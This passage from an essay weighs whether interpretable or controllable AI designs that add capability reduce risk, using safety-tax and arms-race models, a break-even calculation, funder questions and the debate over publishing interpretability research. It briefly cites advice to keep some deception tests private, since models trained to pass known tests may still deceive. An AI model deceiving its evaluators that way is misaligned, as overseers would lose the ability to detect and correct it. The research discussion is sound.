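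Many more people might work on alignment once AGI is close. Soares doubts it, but argues that even if they did, they would have only a few years, which might be enough for work that can be divided among many people but not for work that has to be done in sequence.

AI could weaken this objection by doing the serial work faster. If an automated researcher could do five years of a person's work in one, a 25-year piece of work would take five years. People would then have to decide whether to trust the result, and a controllable design could help most with that decision. A theorem with a machine-checked proof is safe to build on even if an untrustworthy model found it. A persuasive new theory of how minds form goals is much harder to check, and the serial work in Soares's example looks more like developing such a theory.

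### How the safety tax changes over time

Both sides make assumptions about when safety work becomes necessary, and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, offers a way to make them explicit. He asks how much safety is needed to avert the danger at each level of capability, and measures both safety and capability by the money or labour put into them so far. The safety tax is the ratio of the safety investment needed to the capability investment.

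He contrasts two kinds of problem. Once engineers know how to build with fire-resistant materials, they can use them in much larger buildings at little extra cost. Computer security always needs new work, because each advance in computing gives attackers new openings. The table uses invented figures for an AI problem of each kind.

| Total spent on capability | Safety needed if a solution lasts | Tax | Safety needed if the problem keeps growing | Tax |
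| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1bn | $0.01bn | 1% | $0.01bn | 1% |
| $10bn | $5bn | 50% | $5bn | 50% |
| $100bn | $6bn | 6% | $50bn | 50% |

For most technologies, the safety tax probably peaks while researchers are still looking for solutions, then falls to a lower permanent level. Cotton-Barratt thinks the height of the peak matters most for whether developers can coordinate to invest enough in safety. A sudden peak is harder to meet than a gradual one, and people may be more willing to accept a high tax if it is temporary. Safety is also a matter of degree, so a developer who invests less than the full tax accepts a larger risk rather than certain disaster.

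In a follow-up about AI, Cotton-Barratt places the peak at systems somewhat more capable than people. Systems that only match people would struggle to build an independent power base or run a secret laboratory with enough computing power. By the time AI is vastly superhuman, slightly weaker systems may have helped work out how to align it. Between these levels, AI could automate capability research well before safety research, because capability progress is easier to measure. He has limited confidence in this picture.

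If he is right, a controllable design does the most good if it lowers the tax at the peak. Some designs work well in today's systems but become harder to read as they grow, as written reasoning has begun to do. Such a design lowers the tax mainly where it is already low. Its capability gains also bring the peak closer, which leaves governments less time to agree on how to bear the tax there. Useful applications that arrive before the peak could compensate for this. AI that automates safety research would reduce the tax, and AI that helps rival developers reach agreements would make a high tax easier to bear.

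### When cheaper safety makes competitors bolder

A lower tax can also change how much risk developers choose to take. Drivers with seat belts may drive a little faster, which economists call risk compensation. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova et al., 2022) applies this idea to companies competing to build a risky technology. A company can accept more risk to get a more capable system, which is more likely to beat its rivals. If a safety breakthrough reaches every company, each can keep its performance and be safer, or raise its performance and be about as risky as before.

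Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. The result reverses if companies are already at a performance boundary, beyond which extra capability is prohibitively expensive. They can't trade the extra safety for more capability, so their systems become safer. Because careless companies are the ones already at the boundary, a modest breakthrough helps most when companies care little about safety. A large enough breakthrough helps however much they care. Modeling Cooperation notes that the model leaves out breakthroughs that move the boundary itself, as a capability spillover would, and expects these to lead to some risk compensation.

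In that model, total risk rises above its original level only under restrictive assumptions that the modellers think unlikely to hold in practice. A related model makes the rise look more plausible. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, analyse two states that compete for a decisive strategic advantage. Its main assumptions are these:

- Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may advance by a level after each round. At the top level the technology is safe.
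- In every round, a state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy an older and safer version, or wait.
- A disaster costs both states 1, and losing the race costs $e$, which is less than 1. The draft calls $e$ enmity, since bitter rivals mind losing more.
- Where several stable outcomes exist, the analysis takes the one with the least risk.

Suppose two states are at the middle level of knowledge, with the draft's settings for low enmity ($e = 0.3$). When a state gets a chance to act, the older version wins 45% of the time, causes a disaster 5% of the time and otherwise does nothing. The most capable version causes a disaster with probability $r$ and fails harmlessly 5% of the time. If both states use the older version, each has an expected loss of 0.224. If one state switches to the most capable version alone, its expected loss is about $r + 0.014$. Switching therefore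 reduces a state's expected loss once safety research has lowered $r$ below 0.21, and both states then switch.

| Disaster risk of the most capable version | Version both states use | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | Older | 8.7% |
| 20% | Most capable | 21.0% |
| 15% | Most capable | 15.8% |
| 8% | Most capable | 8.4% |

Cutting the most capable version's risk of disaster from 25% to 20% more than doubles the overall risk. Safety researchers have to cut that version's risk to about 8% to bring the overall risk back to its original level. The jump is sharp partly because the states have few versions to choose from. Stafford and colleagues found the same rise and fall in risk when they added more competitors, and also when a disaster harmed only the state that caused it.

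The result changes when enmity is higher. If the penalty for losing is 0.6 instead of 0.3, both states use the most capable version whenever its risk is below about 34%. Cutting that version's risk from 30% to 20% then lowers the chance of disaster from about 32% to 21%, because both states were already using it. In the model, reducing enmity never raises the chance of disaster.

Stafford and colleagues also suggest that researchers might do more good by working on a less potent version, so that states choose it over a riskier one. This is similar to the case for controllable designs. If researchers cut the older version's disaster risk from 5% to 1% in the example above, the chance that the race ends in disaster falls from 8.7% to 1.7%. The most capable version also becomes less attractive, and switching to it is worthwhile only when its risk is below about 15%. Even improving only the older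 version's capability helps. Raising its chance of winning from 45% to 65% lowers the chance of disaster to 6.8%.

This supports welcoming capability gains that stay with a safer design, at least when the competing states are evenly matched. If one state is behind, the same gain can backfire by giving that state's cruder technology a better chance of winning. In the draft, a capable laggard in a bitter rivalry cuts corners on safety, and the leader may then take more risk to finish first.

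There is a little evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. They were playing a simplified game, so the experiment is better evidence about the psychology of racing than about how a company's board would decide.

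Competition also matters in other models, but the effect of extra capability differs among them. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of victory. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms race forever when the risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high. In this model too, a safer technology could remove a reason for restraint.

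*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In their model, adding firms makes the race riskier. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe once it arrives. A detachable gain that lets everyone train models more cheaply would act much like extra resources for every firm.

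A single developer that gets ahead may instead use its lead to improve safety. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a company that takes the risks seriously but hurries because a rival is a year behind. If each additional bit of speed is worth less to the company than the last, any capability gain leads it to put more effort into safety. Redwood Research adds that the effect is weaker in practice because advances leak to rivals through products, new hires, conversations and hacking. A gain is therefore more likely to improve safety if it stays with a cautious developer than if everyone can copy it, in which case it is more likely to intensify the race.

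### Methods that only cautious developers adopt

The race models that predict risk compensation assume that safer technology benefits every competitor. Some advocates of regulation worry that it could instead put cautious developers at a disadvantage. If a safety method takes extra time and no law requires it, cautious developers will adopt it and slow down while reckless developers carry on. The leader then attracts more investment and uses its better models to build the next ones, so a small lead grows. These advocates argue that good safety research combined with weak regulation therefore makes a reckless developer more likely to lead.

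Suppose two developers start at the same point, and the more cautious one progresses 10% more slowly because of its existing checks. After three years, it is about 3.6 months behind. If new optional checks increase the slowdown to 20%, it is more than 7 months behind, before the leader's advantages start to compound.

The argument's weakest step is the assumption that caution always slows a developer down. A safer product may win customers or avoid expensive failures. The argument also applies only to methods with a positive alignment tax, meaning those that make a system worse or more expensive. Even reckless developers would adopt a controllable design that was better or cheaper.

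Developers can see when something has gone wrong in an interpretable model, but they might not act on it. A cautious developer will stop to fix the fault, but that takes time, and a reckless one may release the model anyway. A competitive interpretable design can therefore let more developers inspect their AI without ensuring that they all fix what they find, so rules that require them to fix known faults would still matter.

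### A break-even test

A simple calculation can combine these considerations. Let $q$ be the chance that the leading system uses a controllable design when AI first becomes capable enough to cause a catastrophe. (This isn't the displacement rate, because a design could take over many ordinary tasks without ever leading.) Let $g$ be the difference in catastrophe risk between an opaque leader and a controllable one. The total risk is then

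$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = p_{\text{opaque}} - q\,g$$

where $p_{\text{opaque}}$ is the risk if an opaque system leads. A project that raises $q$ by $s$ lowers the total risk by $s\,g$. If it also brings dangerous capability forward by $t$ months, and each month of lost preparation raises the risk by $m$, it adds $m\,t$. On balance the project helps if

$$s\,g > m\,t$$

For a moonshot, $s$ and $t$ are probability-weighted averages over success and failure. A 10% chance of a design that adds 20 percentage points to $q$ gives an $s$ of 2 percentage points. A 40% chance of bringing danger forward by five months gives a $t$ of 2 months. The chance of bringing danger forward can easily be larger than the chance of success, because a project that misses its main goal can still produce detachable capability gains.

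All the numbers in the table are illustrative. Apart from $t$, they are in percentage points.

| Case | $s$ | $g$ | $t$ (months) | $m$ | Benefit | Cost | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.10 | Helps |
| Controllability fades with scale | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 | Harms |
| Developers take more risk and lose half the safety gap | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | Harms |
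| Serial work is on a tight schedule | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.40 | Harms |
| Controllability fades, but most of the capability gain would have come anyway | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.025 | Helps |

In the starting case, the benefit is 0.02 × 0.08, or 0.16 percentage points, and the downside is 0.10 percentage points. With the other inputs unchanged, the project breaks even when the gap $g$ is 5 points. Someone who thinks gaps of 8 and 2 points are equally likely would expect an average gap of 5, and would have no reason to prefer the project to doing nothing.

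The inputs also tend to move together, because making a controllable design more competitive raises $s$ but may also attract investment that raises $t$. If the capability gain is entirely detachable and makes the controllable design no more competitive, $s$ is zero but $t$ is not, so the project can only do harm unless losing time is an advantage.

$t$ is the easiest of the four inputs to bound. Training budgets have grown about 4.1-fold a year, so a technique that cuts the compute needed for a given result by about a fifth is worth roughly two months of that growth. The acceleration could be smaller if others would have found the technique anyway, or larger if the technique attracts new money. Estimates of $s$ depend on forecasts of what developers will choose. Those forecasts are shaky but can improve as controllable designs reach the market.

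People know least about $g$ and $m$. Estimating $g$ means comparing the chance of catastrophe from two kinds of system that nobody has built at the relevant scale. Researchers don't even agree on the sign of $m$. By Soares's argument, each lost month does a lot of harm if serial work is nearly finished when AGI arrives. If starting work with advanced systems earlier gives researchers more useful time later than it takes away now, $m$ could be negative, and faster progress would count in the project's favour.

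## Deciding whether to fund or publish such work

A funder has to accept or reject a project before anyone knows how much capability it will add or who will use the result, so all the inputs to the break-even test are guesses. Four narrower questions can improve the guesses, and the funder can answer them again with better evidence after the project ends.

### Four questions for a funder

Suppose a foundation receives a proposal to train an interpretable model that summarises patients' medical records.

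The foundation should ask whether others could take the capability gain without the safe design. Applicants should say which part of the model they expect the gain to come from. The grant can also pay for a version of the model without the readable concepts, so that the foundation can compare the two models' scores at the end. After publication, the foundation can look at what other developers copied. For the research on induction heads, this last check would have shown within a year that H3's designers had taken a test task but nothing that makes a model readable.

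The foundation should ask whether the design's compute overhead grows with scale. A good result at one size doesn't show this, so the applicants should plan to train several sizes and state in advance how much extra compute would make them stop. Guide Labs trained models over a thousandfold range of compute and reports that capability and interpretability both improved with scale. That is the right kind of evidence, but it comes from the developer, and Kimi K3 has 350 times as many weights as Guide Labs' Steerling-8B. The foundation should also ask whether doctors can still interpret the larger versions, since a low overhead is of little use if they can't.

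To establish what the model would replace, the applicants can name the hospitals they have in mind and find out what those hospitals use now. A hospital whose staff write every summary by hand has no opaque system to displace. If the model works, the foundation could measure the displacement rate directly by choosing half of the interested hospitals at random, giving them the model a year early and comparing how much opaque AI each half uses.

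The decision to fund or publish depends partly on whether the result would have appeared anyway. The capability gain and the readable design need separate answers, because companies have more reason to rediscover the gain. Before the project, the foundation can count the other groups working on the problem, and afterwards it can look for independent discoveries. If another team that had not seen the work publishes the same training method three months later, the project brought the method forward by only about three months. Past experience may be a poor guide, since some researchers expect that as models get larger, trial and error will become too expensive and companies will look to interpretability for ideas instead.

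A capability gain that can be separated from the safety benefit counts heavily against a project if it would otherwise have taken years to appear, but much less if a competitor was about to publish it.

The foundation should write down its forecasts so that it can later see where it went wrong. But five harmless projects shouldn't reassure it much about the sixth, because most findings have little effect on either safety or capability, while a few have enormous effects.

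### The debate over publishing interpretability research

A researcher with a finished result faces similar questions about whom to show it to. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), the alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued for deciding case by case. Authors should weigh how much a result helps alignment against how much it could help capability, and choose an audience to match. From smallest to largest, the usual audiences are:

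- a few trusted colleagues, who receive a private document
- readers of an online forum where many people care about alignment
- academics, who seldom take notice of anything less formal than a public preprint
- the wider machine learning field, through a major conference

A forum post that goes viral can skip several of these steps.

Hobbhahn and Chan consider publication good unless it helps capability more than alignment. Open work lets more people contribute, draws newcomers into the field and exposes mistakes to criticism. They see the most risk in basic insights into how networks function, because these can suggest new architectures or training methods. Detection tools such as probes carry less risk, and another example of a known mechanism carries very little. They also advise keeping some tests for deception private, because models trained to pass every known test may still deceive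 in ways nobody has tested for.

Hobbhahn and Chan expect a tool's usefulness for capability to be roughly proportional to its usefulness for alignment. If so, an author who holds back the riskiest results also holds back the most valuable ones. Authors may also fail to recognise which results are risky. The study of induction heads would probably have counted as a basic insight under Hobbhahn and Chan's criteria, but although it was a study of transformers, its main effect on capability came through designs that replaced most of the transformer's attention layers.

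In 2023 Hobbhahn and Chan knew of only two capability papers that interpretability research had clearly motivated. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives a longer list of improvements. In 2013, for example, two researchers invented a way to see which parts of an image a classifier relied on, and used it to find a classifier that outperformed the best one at the time. The essay presents these improvements as evidence that interpretability is useful, but they are also a reason for caution for someone worried about spillovers.

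Nate Soares has long publicly supported interpretability research, but in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) he argued that some of it should eventually become private. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that making its research private so early would slow its growth. But he expected that if the field succeeded enough to matter, it would produce serious capability gains before it made AI safe. He proposed a network across organisations whose members would share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance the capability frontier. He thought it much more important to keep direct capability research private than interpretability research.

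One reader replied that secrecy seems to do little harm only if interpretability advances through a single big insight. If progress depends on good software, secrecy does far more harm, because tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix small faults. The reader would accept capabilities arriving six months early in exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their models. With the starting figures from the break-even test, those six months mean a loss of 0.3 percentage points, and the tools would be worth it if they raised the chance of a controllable leading system by about 4 percentage points or more.

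Deciding who belongs in the network would also be hard, because many of the obvious members work for companies that compete on capability. Anthropic, for example, publishes a lot of interpretability research and sells some of the most capable models.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, took a more open view in his comments to Hobbhahn and Chan. He wants a large field that includes academics and people who are excited about capability, and he accepts that such a field will do some harm. He thinks researchers should ask whether a result directly helps someone raise capability without also helping them understand models. He considers tracing less direct effects too difficult and says it mostly leads to paralysis. He cares more about which projects people choose than about what they publish, because work that would do harm if published is probably not worth doing.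 Stephen Casper, another contributor, also thought it was often better to avoid such work. If they are right, funders matter more than editors or reviewers, because funders decide before the work is done.

Nanda's question may be too permissive a test. The study of induction heads would probably have passed because it greatly improved understanding of transformers, but Nanda cites it as an example of the direct effects that concern him. He would be sad to see interpretability researchers gain status by making models better, but a large field includes many people from machine learning whose careers depend on benchmark scores. Critics of open publication add that capability researchers will give the most credit to whatever helps them most.

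Others would change what the field studies and leave publication mostly alone. They favour narrow work on the values a model acts on over general exploration, because they expect findings that could help both safety and capability to help mainly capability, where the problems are easier. They suggest that people who explore widely could publish only results that bear on a specific safety problem.

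That conclusion doesn't quite follow. If there are already many easy ways to raise capability, one more adds little, but a single workable method could be very valuable for an alignment problem that nobody knows how to solve. Narrow work can also have two uses, since a method that reliably changes what a model values would let a company make its model more honest or more inclined to sell things.

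*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to narrower work on problems it considers critical for AGI to go well. The team now measures its progress on proxy tasks. The forum essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that a useful tool doesn't necessarily provide understanding. For example, a tool that describes a model's internal activity in plain words might report thoughts that aren't there. Proxy tasks also pose a problem for funders, because a team may be able to raise its score just by making the model more capable. A good proxy task would measure something that an ordinary capability gain leaves unchanged.

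### What alignment researchers told AE Studio

Most alignment researchers seem willing, at least in principle, to accept some capability spillovers. AE Studio surveyed about 125 grant-funded alignment researchers, recruiting nearly all of them through posts on two online forums and offering to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response (*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*). About 70% somewhat or strongly disagreed that "alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done", according to *The case for a negative alignment tax*. About 65% disagreed that advancing capability and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. The respondents had expected their colleagues to be considerably more hostile to capability work than they were.

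A reader pointed out that both survey statements are extreme. "Some probability" could mean one in a million, and the first statement doesn't specify the size of the advance, so even a very cautious researcher might disagree with it. Two goals are mutually exclusive only if pursuing one completely rules out the other. The survey therefore shows that most respondents reject an absolute ban, but not how much risk they would accept.

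More than 60% of respondents also supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. AE Studio suggests that they thought capability research was already moving so fast that alignment research would hardly speed it up. A follow-up survey could test this by asking, for example, whether respondents would fund a project with a 10% chance of making a controllable design competitive and a 40% chance of bringing dangerous AI forward by five months.

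### Why secrecy conflicts with adoption

Secrecy may prevent harm, but it also undermines the case for welcoming capability gains from safety research. That case depends on people choosing controllable designs over opaque ones, which they cannot do if nobody outside the laboratory can use the controllable ones. If a laboratory built the most interpretable model in the world but shared none of its work, hospitals and banks would keep using the systems they already had.

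Soares's network would be larger than one laboratory but would have a similar problem. Its members would promise not to use their results to advance the capability frontier, but they might have to advance it to make a controllable design competitive with the best opaque systems. The network could make an exception for gains that don't transfer from a safe design to other designs, but its members would first have to agree on how to test whether a gain transfers.

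A company can avoid part of the conflict by keeping its method secret and selling access to the model. Hospitals could then switch to the interpretable model without the company telling its rivals how to build one. But outsiders couldn't easily check whether the concepts shown on the screen had produced the answers. Other developers couldn't adopt the design, and they could still train an opaque model on the interpretable model's answers.

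Secrecy does less harm if the leading developer is the only one whose use of the design matters. Researchers could brief that company privately, and the design might end up in the most dangerous systems without helping anyone else. The researchers would need to know which company was ahead and have good reason to trust it.

A readable design may not stay readable once it is published. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* says that Olah, a pioneer of interpretability research, hopes better tools would let developers design models deliberately instead of trying many techniques and keeping whatever scores well. Developers would then need to understand their models to get the capability gains. Hobbhahn and Chan think this might be better than a world where capability comes from scale and trial and error. But they expect other developers to quickly modify readable architectures by trial and error,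 making them less readable.

### Full, staged and package release

In a full release, a team publishes everything at once, including the code, model weights and experimental results. This gives critics the most to check and the design a good chance of spreading, but nobody can undo it. Outsiders need the comparison with the stripped model to judge whether the gain depends on the safe design, but if the gain can be separated from that design, competitors can use the comparison to see which part to take.

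In a staged release, the team shows its work with a few trusted people first and makes that comparison before going further. In the starting case of the break-even test, publishing a project has a net benefit of 0.06 percentage points if its gain is inseparable, but does 0.10 points of harm if the gain is fully detachable. If the two cases are equally likely, releasing the work immediately does 0.02 points of harm on average. A team that publishes only inseparable gains can expect a benefit of 0.03 points, provided that the test is reliable, nothing leaks and the delay does no harm. In practice delay does some harm, because opaque systems keep improving and gaining users. A team should therefore set an end date for each stage and decide what it needs to find out by then.

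A package release offers the safe design as one working product that includes the model, tools for reading and correcting it, and evidence that those tools work. The aim is to make the full package easier to use than any part alone. Guide Labs announced something close to this with *Steerling-8B*, releasing the model's weights along with code for interacting with it. The company presents control over concepts as a replacement for thousands of safety training examples.

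Guide Labs' release was more convenient for competitors than for customers. It left out the fine-tuning code, which a hospital would probably want so it could adapt the model to its own records. Guide Labs put the source code under a permissive open-source licence but offered the weights for research and evaluation, so a competitor could reuse the code freely, while a hospital would need to check whether it could use the model. A release that was easier for customers to use and harder for competitors to copy would do more to displace opaque systems.

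A package can't stop a determined engineer from removing the readable parts. A licence might forbid removing them, but it would be hard to enforce against a company that trained a new model using the same idea. The better protection is to make the readable parts useful to customers, for example by letting a hospital fix a fault without retraining the model.

### Three cases

The table applies the four questions to an efficient architecture inspired by interpretability (H3 and its successors), a layer of readable concepts inside a language model (Steerling-8B) and ARIA's open proof-checking toolkit. The last row gives the form of release that seems to suit each.

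| | Efficient architecture | Concept layer | Proof-checking toolkit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can others take the gain without the safe design? | Yes, all of it | Unknown without a stripped model | Yes for reasoning ability, no for the proofs |
| Does the cost grow with scale? | There is no safe design to pay for | Not so far, according to the developer | Checking is cheap, but writing specifications may not be |
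| What would it replace? | Attention layers in opaque models | Perhaps opaque models in jobs that need traceable answers | Mostly unverified software |
| Would it have appeared anyway? | Probably, somewhat later | The capability probably, the readable layer less likely | Better provers yes, worked specifications less likely |
| Release | Staged | Package | Full |

The efficient architecture is the hardest to justify, because it improved opaque models without replacing them with anything safer. The only defense of studying induction heads is what the work taught people about transformers. A staged release might not have changed much, since the reviewers would have had to foresee how other researchers would use the finding.

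The concept layer is the most uncertain case. A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, warns that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Changing a concept does change the output, because each concept contributes directly to the score for the next word, but earlier layers may already have determined the decision in some other way. Before funding a much larger model, a funder could fund a stripped version of the current one and tests of whether changing a concept has the effect its label implies.

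The toolkit is useful only if outsiders use it, so keeping it secret would defeat its purpose. Releasing it probably wouldn't add much to what AI can do or replace much opaque AI, so funders should judge it mainly by how much important software it makes more secure.
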